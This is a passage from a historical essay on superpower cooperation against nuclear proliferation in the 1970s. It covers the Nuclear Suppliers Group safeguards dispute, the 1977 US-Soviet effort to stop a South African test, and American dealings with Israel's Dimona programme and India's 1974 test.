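The negotiators argued longest over whether a buyer should have to open all its nuclear plants to inspection or only the ones it had bought. Treaty members already had to accept inspection of all their plants, known as full-scope safeguards, so a new requirement would mainly affect countries outside the treaty. Under the narrower rule, such a country could buy a power reactor that was inspected and build a secret plutonium reactor of its own nearby, and the supplier's training would help it run both.

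Canada, whose reactor India had used, pressed hardest for full-scope safeguards. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour and expected two more to follow if France agreed. France called the idea "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that, like France, had rejected the treaty. It suggested a "contamination" rule instead, under which safeguards would follow nuclear material from an exported plant into any other plant that handled it. French officials said this would be practically equivalent, but a country could still have run a separate, unsafeguarded chain of plants on its own uranium.

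The United States had included comprehensive safeguards in its original proposals, at least for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. But Kissinger now stayed out of the argument because he did not want to lose France's participation. Britain tried to broker a compromise, but nobody accepted it, and France agreed only to consider the matter again later.

After President Carter took office in January 1977, his diplomats began to lobby for full-scope safeguards, which Moscow was already pressing for. At the London meeting that April, Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed adding these safeguards to the guidelines. *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912*, a summary of a British record, says that most delegations supported the draft but the French did not. American records list West Germany as an opponent too. In her essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Bidgood writes that Moscow regularly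 sided with the strict exporters in London, and that Washington joined forces with Moscow more often than with France, West Germany or Japan.

In 1976 Morokhov told British officials that recent American actions had discouraged him, and mentioned that the Soviet Union had protested over an American safeguards paper circulated in Vienna, according to *Pages 26-32 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023).

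The Soviet Union also had fairly little business to lose from the new rule, and less than French and West German companies did, because most of its customers belonged to the treaty. When the guidelines were ready for publication, Czechoslovakia and Poland declared that they would supply listed items only to countries whose entire nuclear programme was under safeguards. The Soviet Union promised only to "continue its efforts to secure agreement" among suppliers on that principle. This did not bind Moscow to act alone, and it later supplied Argentina without full-scope safeguards. Soviet leaders probably wanted the rule, but only if their competitors accepted it too.

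### West Germany's sale to Brazil

The Brazilian contract shows the consequences of the concessions to France. On 27 June 1975, eight days after the second London meeting, West Germany agreed to help Brazil, which had not joined the treaty, build up to eight power reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a pilot reprocessing plant. The deal covered nearly all the technologies that the group was trying to restrain.

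American officials had known about the negotiations for months. In March the West German ambassador told Fred Iklé, head of the American disarmament agency, in a note that Bonn had obtained the "best results possible" from Brazil, according to the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. Kissinger's staff thought Bonn's safeguards were too loose. They used the sale to argue for bringing France into the group quickly, since West Germany would not discuss its exports there without France. But Kissinger had promised that the group's decisions would not be retroactive, in order to protect French contracts, so the November guidelines did not cover the Brazilian contract either.

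Washington had to deal with Bonn and Brazil separately. It had some leverage over Brazil, which wanted American fuel for two of the German-built reactors and needed a new agreement to get it, as Scowcroft explained to Ford in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. Bonn required inspection of the plants it supplied and of any copies, but refused when Carter pressed it in 1977 to cancel the enrichment and reprocessing parts of the deal. Moscow could do little except complain. TASS, the Soviet news agency, criticised the Brazilian deal and a French sale to South Africa, according to *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023).

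Most of the plants were never built, and the German enrichment method worked poorly. In the 1980s the Brazilian navy enriched uranium outside safeguards, using centrifuges it had developed itself. The export guidelines could not have covered those centrifuges even if they had applied to the contract. Full-scope safeguards would have covered them if Brazil had accepted such safeguards as a condition of buying German reactors.

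French and West German policy became stricter in these years. Elliott and Marcum of the National Security Council staff reported to the White House in early 1976 that France had apparently decided to export no more reprocessing technology. West Germany announced a similar halt in June 1977, with an exception for Brazil. The guidelines, direct American pressure and domestic politics all contributed to both decisions. Regular meetings also made it harder for either government to object that it was giving up sales while the other continued.

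### The charge of a "secret cartel"

The group met in secret, but newspapers soon found out. An article in the *Financial Times* in October 1975 alarmed British officials, who feared it would drive France away. Developing countries objected that industrial states were deciding privately which technology others could have. Article IV of the treaty had promised them the fullest possible exchange of peaceful technology, and some of the countries making the new rules kept their own enrichment and reprocessing plants.

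The suppliers first responded by enlarging the group. In 1976 they admitted Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland, and Switzerland joined the following year. They discussed inviting customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. In September 1977 they agreed to publish the guidelines. American officials had hesitated because the text did not require full-scope safeguards, but they wanted to answer the charge that the group was a "secret cartel". Fifteen governments sent the text to the IAEA on 11 January 1978, and the agency published it in February.

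In their letters, which the IAEA published with the guidelines, the governments wrote that safeguards and promises not to build weapons should play no part in the competition for sales. This is a reasonable answer to part of the charge, because an ordinary cartel restricts supply to raise prices, while these suppliers mainly wanted to stop buyers from playing one company against another to get looser inspections. Publication also showed buyers which conditions they would face, but it did not answer the complaint about inequality. Buyers still had no part in writing the rules, and the guidelines' call for "restraint" let suppliers refuse a plant even to a treaty member that accepted every inspection.

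### The end of the meetings and the talks that continued

The whole group met for the last time that decade on 20 and 21 September 1977. France said that further meetings would anger developing countries and that the group had achieved its purpose. Carter was more concerned with reprocessing than with export rules in general, and had proposed an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, who was responsible for Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had kicked the full-scope question "into the long grass".

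In talks with British officials in April 1978, the Soviet side supported continuing the group and stressed the need for agreement on full-scope safeguards, according to *Pages 21-25 from FCO 66/1098*. Britain and West Germany also favoured more meetings. Stewart argues that the group could have coordinated controls on dual-use goods if it had kept meeting, even without settling the full-scope dispute. That seems likely for the Western manufacturers, but Britain's unwillingness to consult Moscow about Pakistan suggests that the group would still not have handled the most sensitive cases.

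The United States and the Soviet Union continued to meet bilaterally. Bidgood reports that their senior officials discussed a broad range of proliferation issues every six months during much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies. These consultations continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. They were probably easier to preserve because they were private, needed no legislative approval, and required neither side to make a public concession.

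The talks gave the two governments a regular place to raise complaints and prepare for conferences, but Stoessel's objection to a purely bilateral arrangement still applied, because the two powers could not set French or West German export policy by themselves. The talks also did not stop Moscow from seeking Argentina's business in 1980.

### Revival after 1991 and the exception for India

The suppliers met in The Hague in March 1991, for the first time in more than thirteen years. Stewart and the National Security Archive connect the revival with the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. But the Gulf War had ended only days before the meeting, and international inspectors did not begin uncovering the programme's full extent until later that spring. This timing suggests that worries about Iraq's purchases helped bring the suppliers together, and that the inspectors' discoveries made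 agreement easier afterwards. Soviet officials at first wanted to include major customers such as India, but accepted a meeting of the existing members.

In Warsaw in April 1992, the group adopted two rules it had failed to agree on in the 1970s. The first made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. The second set up a separate list of dual-use goods, and members would tell one another when they refused a sale so that the buyer could not simply turn to another country. France had blocked the first rule since 1975, but it was about to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and no longer had a principled reason to oppose it.

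In September 2008, at the request of the United States, the group made a large exception for India. It allowed sales of reactors and fuel for India's civil programme, although India had not joined the treaty and would keep its military plants closed to inspectors. India separated its civil and military plants, placed the civil ones under safeguards and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. Supporters argued that this brought more of India's programme under inspection. Critics replied that India had gained a benefit previously reserved for states that gave up the bomb, and that other states outside the treaty would ask for the same.

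Russia supported the exception. It had already angered other members by agreeing to supply India in the 1990s, and both it and France wanted to sell more reactors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted for a time, and any one of them could have blocked the decision under the consensus rule. France had used that rule to hold out against stricter standards in 1975, but these smaller countries would have had to oppose the United States, Russia and France together, and they gave way.

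## The 1977 effort to stop a South African nuclear test

On 6 August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. Seventeen days later President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to hold one. This is the clearest case of the two powers sharing intelligence, and Bidgood describes their collaboration as "sustained, multi-faceted, and successful". It was successful in the narrow sense that the test did not take place, but South Africa had no enriched uranium for a nuclear explosion that month, and it went on to build six bombs.

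### South Africa's programme before the crisis

South Africa mined a great deal of uranium and had an enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors could not enter the plant. Its scientists had been working on nuclear explosives since the early 1970s, officially for mining and other civil purposes. Most of the world condemned its government for apartheid, the system of racial segregation and white minority rule. In 1975 Cuban troops with Soviet weapons had arrived in Angola, to the north-west.

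In 1977 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, tried to work out what South African leaders wanted from a bomb. Its study, *South Africa Motivations and Capabilities for Nuclear Proliferation*, concluded that a bomb would be of limited use against guerrillas or neighbouring states. It would be more useful against Cuba and the Soviet Union, because a threat to use it would force the United States and Western Europe to step in and restrain both sides. The study also noted that the South African army was short of men.

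They also criticised the American response. Officials had prepared to send a team to inspect the site, much as they had sent experts to Taiwan earlier that year. But South Africa, unlike Taiwan, had no American protection to lose.

### From Brezhnev's message to Carter's announcement

In his message, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He also wrote to the leaders of Britain, France and West Germany. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* gives 8 August as the date of the letter to Britain.

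TASS published the accusation the same day. Warren Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, then told Carter that the United States had "no evidence" of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else in South Africa. But he mentioned a December 1976 report of "criticality" experiments near the Valindaba plant. Such experiments measure how close an assembly of nuclear material is to a chain reaction, and these could have been weapons research. Christopher added that the plant could make enough highly enriched uranium for a small weapons programme.

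On 10 August Christopher sent the White House a draft reply to Brezhnev asking for the site's "geographic coordinates, size, configuration, and exact nature" (Christopher 1977, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*), presumably to help aim American satellites. It is unclear whether Moscow supplied these details. South Africa meanwhile told Washington only that its nuclear work was peaceful, which India had also said of its 1974 explosion.

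Three days later, American officials thought the Soviet claim was probably true. In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), Philip Farley proposed asking France to join a request to inspect the site, and ending all American nuclear cooperation with South Africa if it refused. French participation mattered because a French company was building South Africa's first two power reactors. Farley also wanted to warn Israel not to associate itself with South Africa on the matter, and suggested a possible emergency meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

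In a 14 August letter to the French foreign minister, sent by telegram (State Department, *South African Nuclear Test Issue*, 1977), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance said that American technical intelligence confirmed a facility with many features of an underground test site. He added that Washington was asking Moscow to do nothing for a week that might hinder practical steps to prevent an explosion. The next day Carter told Brezhnev privately that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report, according to a newspaper article from the time (*S.A. action eases East-West strain*, Papers Past).

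William Bowdler, the American ambassador, passed on Carter's warning that a nuclear explosion would have "most serious consequences" for relations with the United States. On 19 August, *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* (Vance, 1977) set out the American evidence. The historian Anna-Mart van Wyk obtained the letter from the South African archives. France approached South Africa separately and cited evidence from Washington. British officials did not plan to mention any evidence, although the State Department reminded them on 20 August that they had it. Nonproarchive's *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023), a summary of a British file, describes a "stormy meeting" at which South African officials denied the charge.

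The Americans were working against a deadline. A United Nations conference against apartheid was to open in Lagos, Nigeria, on 22 August, and they expected African governments to demand sanctions there. On 19 August Washington therefore stopped pressing for an immediate inspection. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977), Vance offered to take South Africa's word if it gave three assurances:

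- It did not have nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop them for any purpose.
- The Kalahari site was not for testing them.
- No nuclear explosive test of any kind would take place in South Africa.

On 22 August Christopher told Dobrynin about the first and third South African assurances but not the second, according to the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow. Dobrynin called the assurances a first step in the right direction. The second may not have been firm yet, since a State Department cable sent early that day still described the assurances as "partial", or Christopher may not have wanted to repeat a denial that Soviet photographs contradicted.

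Carter announced all three at a press conference the next day. *Telegram from South African Embassy in the US* (Wilson Center, 1977) reports that he also called on South Africa to place its nuclear programme under international safeguards.

Washington had reduced its demands considerably in ten days. Farley had listed what the United States should insist on if an inspection confirmed that this was a test site.

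| What Farley wanted on 13 August | What South Africa had given by 23 August |
|---|---|
| Inspection of the site | No inspection |
| Dismantlement of the site | A denial that it was a test site |
| A declaration never to test | A promise of no test in South Africa |
| Safeguards on all nuclear plants | Nothing |
| Steps to ratify the treaty | Nothing |

### Why officials distrusted the promise

State Department officials knew these terms were weak. In *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a memorandum prepared for Carter on 22 August, they warned that he might become the "unilateral guarantor" of a state able to test at very short notice. They still thought the Kalahari facility was probably a test site. Other governments might conclude that they too could build a test site, and even assemble a device, as long as they did not explode it.

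Joining the treaty would not have solved the problem quickly. Safeguards applied to declared nuclear material, and South Africa had declared none in the Kalahari, so inspectors would have had no right to enter the site. A new member also normally had eighteen months before safeguards took effect, and Valindaba could have made a significant amount of highly enriched uranium in that time.

Within two days of Carter's announcement, Prime Minister John Vorster suggested in a speech that South Africa might one day have to tell the world "so far and no further". According to Papers Past, Finance Minister Owen Horwood then told a party congress that if South Africa ever wished to do other things with its nuclear potential, it would "jolly well do so". Foreign Minister Pik Botha quickly reaffirmed the assurances, and Horwood had to explain himself. In October, Vorster told an American television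 interviewer that he was not aware of having promised Carter anything.

In early September Carter decided to ask South Africa to commit itself to the treaty at once and submit Valindaba to inspection. In return, the United States would supply low-enriched fuel for the two French reactors, but no highly enriched uranium until South Africa showed that it was willing to cooperate. *South Africa* (Brzezinski, 1977), a memorandum from the president's national security adviser, records these terms. Carter also approved another approach to Moscow.

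### When Washington had the photographs and how Moscow knew

Bidgood points out that declassified documents show the United States took its first pictures of the test site on 4 July, more than four weeks before Brezhnev's message. This complicates the usual account, in which a Soviet satellite found the site on 3 and 4 July and Moscow alerted an unsuspecting Washington about a month later.

Photographs of the site could have gone unexamined for some time, because American satellites photographed far more ground than analysts could study closely, and some still returned their film to earth in capsules. Christopher's memorandum of 8 August is good evidence that the State Department did not know about the site when the Soviet message arrived. It is weaker evidence that the intelligence agencies did not know, because they could have noticed something in July without passing it on. When Bidgood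 wrote her essay, she and her colleagues were still trying to find out when anyone had analysed the pictures.

It is also unclear why Moscow searched a remote part of the Kalahari. The Soviet Union had a spy in the South African navy, Dieter Gerhardt, whom the United States and South Africa caught in 1983. TheCollector's *Why Did South Africa Relinquish Its Nuclear Weapons?* says Gerhardt revealed the site, but it cites no proof and wrongly places the site near the Pelindaba research centre, hundreds of kilometres from the Kalahari shafts. Bidgood, more cautiously, thinks Moscow probably risked exposing a spy by sharing what it knew, but says Soviet officials seem to have acknowledged only satellite evidence.

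A tip from a spy is plausible and would explain why a Soviet satellite photographed the site, but not why an American satellite photographed it on the same weekend. Both powers might have received a tip, or the American satellite might have been surveying a wide area. The Soviet Union certainly shared its conclusion, but the evidence does not show how much it revealed about its sources.

### Public accusations and private messages

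The TASS reports accused the United States, its NATO allies and Israel of helping South Africa to get the bomb, while Moscow was privately asking several of those governments for help in stopping the test. The reports came just before the Lagos conference, and British officials suspected that Soviet leaders wanted to make an impression there. The accusation had some basis, because the United States had supplied South Africa's first research reactor and the highly enriched uranium for it, although neither was the source of the material for South Africa's bombs.

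Soviet leaders could have embarrassed Washington much more than they did. Carter's officials feared that critics would accuse the United States of complicity once people learned that it had confirmed the site and then accepted verbal assurances. They thought that Moscow, which could watch the Kalahari for itself, was especially likely to cause trouble. But when Gromyko spoke to the United Nations General Assembly on 27 September, the American diplomat James Leonard found his remarks on the issue "careful and moderate". Moscow seems to have continued its propaganda, but at a level that did not endanger the private exchange.

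The standing contacts over export rules and arms control made this exchange easier. Cooperating was somewhat risky for Washington, which needed South African help in the negotiations over white-ruled Rhodesia and over Namibia, a territory that South Africa occupied. Moscow risked less because South Africa was an enemy that fought Soviet-backed forces, and the Soviet Union had no trade or alliance with it to lose.

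### What test South Africa had planned

South Africa planned to use the same basic design as the Hiroshima bomb. Each of its later bombs needed about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The enrichment plant at Valindaba produced none until January 1978 and had not made enough for a bomb until late 1979. The Nuclear Museum reports that the country had only a rudimentary device in 1977 and that historians think the planned test was a "dry run".

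South African officials later said that their scientists intended to put everything except the enriched uranium into the shaft, check that the mechanism and instruments worked, and carry out a real explosion about a year later. American officials did not know this, though the State Department noted in a cable of 22 August that a test did not appear imminent.

The shafts also puzzled the Livermore analysts, because they seemed too shallow to contain a useful first test. The analysts estimated that one was 120 to 150 metres deep and could fully contain an explosion of at most 3.5 kilotons, and that the other was 77.5 metres deep and could contain at most 0.5 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of conventional explosive.) These figures imply that the largest explosion a hole can contain rises with the cube of its depth, so a small error in the depth causes a much larger error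 in the yield. History News Network gives the depth of both shafts as 750 feet, or about 229 metres. By the same rule, a hole that deep would contain about 12 or 13 kilotons, close to the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. If the greater depth is right, the shafts were suitable for the test that South Africa planned for 1978.

In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union prevented a rehearsal for a nuclear test and probably the test itself. A successful test would have shown every government in the region that South Africa had the bomb, and might have encouraged others to build their own. But preventing it did little to hinder the weapons programme, because South Africa could be reasonably confident that the type of bomb it was developing would work without a test, as the United States had been with the Hiroshima bomb.

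### Which pressure worked

South Africa's state arms company, Armscor, later said in a statement quoted by The Independent that the country's leader ended the preparations when he learned that "international opinion turned against him". This supports the view that exposure was decisive, though a company defending its record had reason to prefer that explanation to saying that the government gave in to threats. The newspaper writes that Carter and other Western leaders intervened after Vorster's defiant speech and that he then backed down, but their main warnings and his government's assurances came before the speech.

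Because security around the site was light, the Livermore analysts thought that South Africa "may well have wanted the site to be discovered", perhaps to gain attention from the West. But South Africa denied the site's purpose and abandoned it. A government that wanted attention would probably have kept the site to bargain with.

South Africa's concessions help compare the effects of exposure and Western threats. The United States had the same leverage behind all its demands, including fuel supplies and the wider relationship, but South Africa accepted only those that required it to give up little. It gave up a site that foreign satellites were now watching, but refused to open Valindaba or join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exposure had already made secret preparation at the site impossible. The threats made it dangerous to go ahead openly, but they were not strong enough to make South Africa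 give up anything it valued more.

The Soviet Union appears, on present evidence, to have exposed the test preparations, but it played no direct part in the approaches to South Africa. Its knowledge of the preparations also put pressure on the United States. Farley argued for acting immediately, partly because the Soviet Union, American allies and developing countries were looking to the United States for early action. He warned that other states might take the matter to the Security Council if the United States hesitated. Before Brezhnev's message, American officials might have handled the problem slowly and privately, as they had several others.

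The 1977 effort was a fairly weak form of joint pressure, because Moscow supplied information and publicity while the Western governments made the threats. South Africa could not have turned to the Soviet Union for protection, so the crisis did not test whether Moscow would refuse to help a hold-out that wanted to change sides.

### The arms embargo and the limits of sanctions

On 4 November 1977 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 418, which required all states to stop selling arms to South Africa. It was the first mandatory arms embargo against a member of the United Nations. The Council also expressed concern that South Africa was close to producing nuclear weapons and told governments not to help it make them. But the immediate cause of the resolution was repression under apartheid. The activist Steve Biko had died in September after police beat him, and the government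 had banned many opposition groups in October.

The embargo left out the measures that would have hurt South Africa most. A few days earlier, the United States, Britain and France had vetoed broader proposals for sanctions. The resolution's nuclear clause covered work on weapons but not civil nuclear trade, so the French reactor project went ahead. South Africa also made many of its own arms and had been able to buy almost everything else despite a voluntary embargo in place since 1963.

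Cutting off conventional arms could have made the bomb more attractive. Two months before the resolution, the Livermore analysts had written that a possible shortage of weapons and soldiers made a nuclear weapon appealing as a substitute. They also thought South Africa probably did not fear economic punishment much, because it believed industrial countries would always need its minerals.

Supplying nuclear fuel gave the United States its most direct influence on the programme, but this influence faded. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 allowed the president to stop fuel exports to countries without full-scope safeguards. By January 1979, South Africa's ambassador in Washington, Donald Sole, thought the Carter administration would probably allow no more shipments, according to the Wilson Center. The threat to withhold fuel could no longer influence South African leaders if they expected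 to lose it anyway. South Africa later bought enriched uranium in Europe for its power reactors and made its own fuel for its research reactor.

Pauly's assurance dilemma was especially severe here, because most governments objected to apartheid as well as to the nuclear programme. South African leaders could reasonably expect sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they gave up the bomb. American officials considered a way around this in September 1980, when Christopher asked for further study of an arrangement that included an American promise on nuclear sanctions at the United Nations (*South African Nuclear Problem*, 1980). The promise would take effect only after South Africa had effective safeguards in place. Carter lost the election in November, and South Africa did not accept full-scope safeguards until 1991.

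Britain was also unwilling to escalate. In July 1978 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would raise the Kalahari site at the United Nations as a threat to peace. The minister, Evan Luard, refused because he thought urging South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty was more promising, and he repeated South Africa's denial that the site was for nuclear explosions (Hansard, 1978). American intelligence officers had recently admitted in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* (National Security Archive) that they were "far from certain" what the South Africans were doing.

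### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a flash of light somewhere over the southern oceans. In their first message to Britain, summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 40-41 from FCO 105259* (2023), the Americans said the signal was consistent with a small nuclear test in the atmosphere but not conclusive. The flash could have come from the South Atlantic, Antarctica, southern Africa or part of the Indian Ocean. The Americans also asked whether the British had noticed any unusual activity in the air or on the ground.

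A panel of scientists working for the CIA reported in October that the evidence was consistent with a nuclear explosion, but a later White House panel thought the signal was probably not from an explosion and might have come from a small meteoroid hitting the satellite. Some intelligence officials considered this conclusion a whitewash, according to research by William Burr and Avner Cohen copied in Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal*. A finding that South Africa or Israel had tested a weapon would have been very awkward for Carter.

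If the flash was a test, it is uncertain who was responsible. CIA documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* (1990) say that South Africa "almost certainly" carried out a test. South Africa denied it. The country had barely enough enriched uranium for one bomb in September 1979, and the IAEA later examined its production records and found no sign that a bomb's worth was missing. This makes a test of a South African weapon unlikely. Burr and Cohen discuss the possibility of an Israeli test with South African help, which would not have needed South African uranium.

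If South Africa did help with such a test at sea, it would not necessarily have broken the third assurance of August 1977, which covered only tests "in South Africa". The Kalahari effort had depended heavily on a visible site. Washington could confront South Africa over two shafts in the desert, but it could not plausibly threaten a government over a test at sea when its own experts disagreed about whether it had happened.

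### How South Africa gave up its bombs

South Africa finished its first bomb with an enriched core around the end of 1979. Over the next ten years it completed six and began a seventh. Its leaders planned to keep them secret at first, then reveal them privately to Western governments if the country faced serious danger, and test one publicly only as a last resort. In the late 1980s engineers returned to the Kalahari and inspected one of the shafts, so the 1977 exposure had not permanently ended interest in testing.

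President F. W. de Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon ordered the programme closed. Workers melted down the enriched uranium, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. In March 1993, de Klerk publicly admitted for the first time that the bombs had existed. Inspectors then examined the records and remaining equipment and found no evidence that any bomb had survived.

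The reasons for building the bombs had largely disappeared by then. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola as part of a settlement that gave Namibia independence. De Klerk was also preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid, which gave him a chance to end the country's isolation. Some critics think that white leaders simply did not want a black majority government to inherit nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much this mattered. Years of sanctions probably made a return to normal trade more attractive, but South Africa gave up the bomb only when its leaders could expect real relief and no longer feared a Soviet-backed attack.

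## Israel, India and Pakistan: bombs the superpowers did not stop

Israel, India and Pakistan, unlike South Africa, still have the nuclear weapons they developed during these decades. Each of these governments was on good terms with at least one superpower, which could have withheld arms, money or nuclear supplies. Washington and Moscow opposed all three programmes, mostly sincerely, but each time they gave other goals priority.

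### American inspections of Dimona

Israel began building a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in the late 1950s with French help. American officials were slow to recognise it. According to the National Security Archive, embassy staff flying near the site by helicopter in September 1960 asked what it was, and an Israeli official said it was a textile factory. The archive's *Dimona Revealed* reports that a CIA inquiry later found some intelligence offices had held revealing information since April 1958.

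In December 1960 an American intelligence committee concluded that Dimona was a weapons project and would include a reprocessing plant. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) calls this the only known American report to say so unequivocally. Later reports treated the reprocessing plant as an open question until the late 1960s. When the American ambassador asked whether Israel planned to build nuclear weapons, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion answered "Absolutely not", according to Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb*.

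Kennedy pressed Ben-Gurion and his successor, Levi Eshkol, to admit American experts to Dimona regularly. He had good reason to, because an intelligence estimate of January 1963, published by the National Security Archive, found that Dimona at full capacity could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Eshkol agreed, and American teams visited through most of the 1960s. These visits were much weaker than IAEA safeguards, since Israel controlled their timing and what the experts saw. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) recounts that the experts usually left reassured. But Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor on a private trip, told American diplomats in Tel Aviv in January 1965 that Israel had already begun a weapons programme.

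Kennedy and Johnson also used the visits to reassure President Nasser of Egypt, passing him the favorable results in the hope of discouraging him from seeking a bomb. According to a study reposted by the Jewish Virtual Library, Eshkol preferred to keep Nasser guessing and gave in to Johnson on sharing the results only in June 1964. Because Washington had a use for a clean report, it may have been less eager to demand a thorough inspection.

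In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the American embassy that Israel had finished or nearly finished a reprocessing plant and was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence office thought some of this plausible and wanted the next visiting experts to investigate. The department's Near East bureau had reservations, and the ambassador, Walworth Barbour, wrote that he was pleased by its caution, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Israel had a nuclear device by the end of that year. The experts never found the plant, which was underground.

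### The Nixon–Meir understanding of 1969

In 1968 Israel wanted to buy fifty American F-4 Phantom jets. Paul Warnke, the Pentagon official negotiating the sale, tried to make it conditional on Israel joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel offered only its usual promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Warnke argued that a country introduced nuclear weapons once it had all the parts of one. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli ambassador, thought that only a test or a public announcement would count. President Johnson told Warnke to stop pressing the Israelis, and each government kept its own definition.

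Warnke became convinced that Israel was already a nuclear power in practice. In February 1969 he urged Melvin Laird, President Nixon's new defence secretary, to press Israel hard. Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 …*, show that most senior officials came to favour some pressure. The State Department wanted to try persuasion first, while the Pentagon wanted to be tough from the start. Laird's deputy, David Packard, wrote in July that failing to act "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

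Washington had serious reasons not to press Israel over its nuclear program. A paper from the debate, quoted in The National Interest's *Israel's Nuclear Weapons*, warned that such pressure could use up influence Washington needed for an Arab–Israeli peace settlement. Some officials also feared that withholding the Phantoms would make Israel more determined to build nuclear weapons.

Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, was considering the smaller aim of keeping an Israeli bomb secret. In a draft memorandum of 19 July, he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". A publicly known Israeli bomb might lead Moscow to give the Arab states a nuclear guarantee, and he thought the Soviets might prefer not to know. Nixon then ruled out using the Phantoms as leverage, so when Packard and Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson met Rabin on 29 July,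 they could ask for assurances but had nothing to threaten him with.

On 26 September 1969 Nixon met alone with Golda Meir, who had succeeded Eshkol. No record of their conversation has surfaced in either country's archives. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), later documents suggest that she promised not to test a weapon or reveal that Israel had one, and that Nixon agreed to stop pressing her. In October Rabin answered the July questions, saying that Israel would not become a nuclear power, would decide about the treaty after its election, and would not deploy strategic missiles before 1972. Richardson complained that the answer on "introduction" was "not directly responsive", as papers released by the U.S. Department of State (1969) show.

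Rabin told Kissinger in February 1970 that Israel did not intend to join the treaty. The White House ended the visits to Dimona, apparently without telling the officials who arranged them, since one of them was still trying to schedule the next visit that June. The Americans on the last visit, in 1969, had complained that Israel restricted what they could see and that their own government would not support a real inspection.

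Nixon had accepted Israel's bomb in return for secrecy. This understanding may have strengthened Israel's restraint, but Israel probably gave up little by agreeing to it, because Eshkol had already avoided testing when he had the chance. By 1966 Israel could probably have tested within about a year, according to the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six Day War*. But Nasser had publicly threatened war that year, and the Arms Control Association's *Crossing the Threshold* argues that Eshkol knew a test could provoke one.

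### Moscow and the Israeli bomb

The Soviet Union had almost nothing to withhold from Israel, and it broke off diplomatic relations during the war of June 1967. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that Soviet leaders helped provoke that war partly to stop the Israeli bomb. They cite a Soviet record of an Israeli communist leader warning the Soviet ambassador about the programme in December 1965. A reviewer in The Washington Times (2007) accepted their evidence that the Soviet Union was involved in Egyptian planning but was not convinced by their claim that it had planned a large-scale intervention.

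On 21 February 1978 the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, gave Secretary of State Vance a note asking about press reports that the CIA believed Israel had nuclear weapons. In it Moscow urged the United States to bring Israel into the treaty, according to an American memorandum at the National Security Archive. Vance replied on 16 March with the U.S. Department of State's *Non-Paper to Dobrynin on Israeli Nuclear Capability* (1978). It said that Israel denied having nuclear weapons and had promised not to introduce them first, and that Washington accepted these assurances. It added that Israel's membership of the treaty could best wait for significant progress towards peace, and suggested that Moscow try to persuade Algeria and South Yemen to join in the meantime.

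American intelligence had been convinced since at least 1975 that Israel had the bomb, so Vance gave Moscow an assurance that his own government's analysts did not believe. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1978) records that he also answered a Soviet question about South African test plans at the same lunch. Seven months earlier the two governments had worked together through the same private channel to stop a South African test, but Washington would not use that channel against Israel.

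### India's test and Moscow's muted reaction

CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor behind India's nuclear test of May 1974, used heavy water that the United States had agreed in 1956 to provide. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the contracts did not rule out a nuclear explosion as a peaceful use. In 1970 Washington told India in writing that it would not consider any explosion peaceful. Schneider (1974) recalled this warning in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a message he sent from the American embassy in New Delhi on the day of the test. He also cited a 1972 Canadian opinion that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap.

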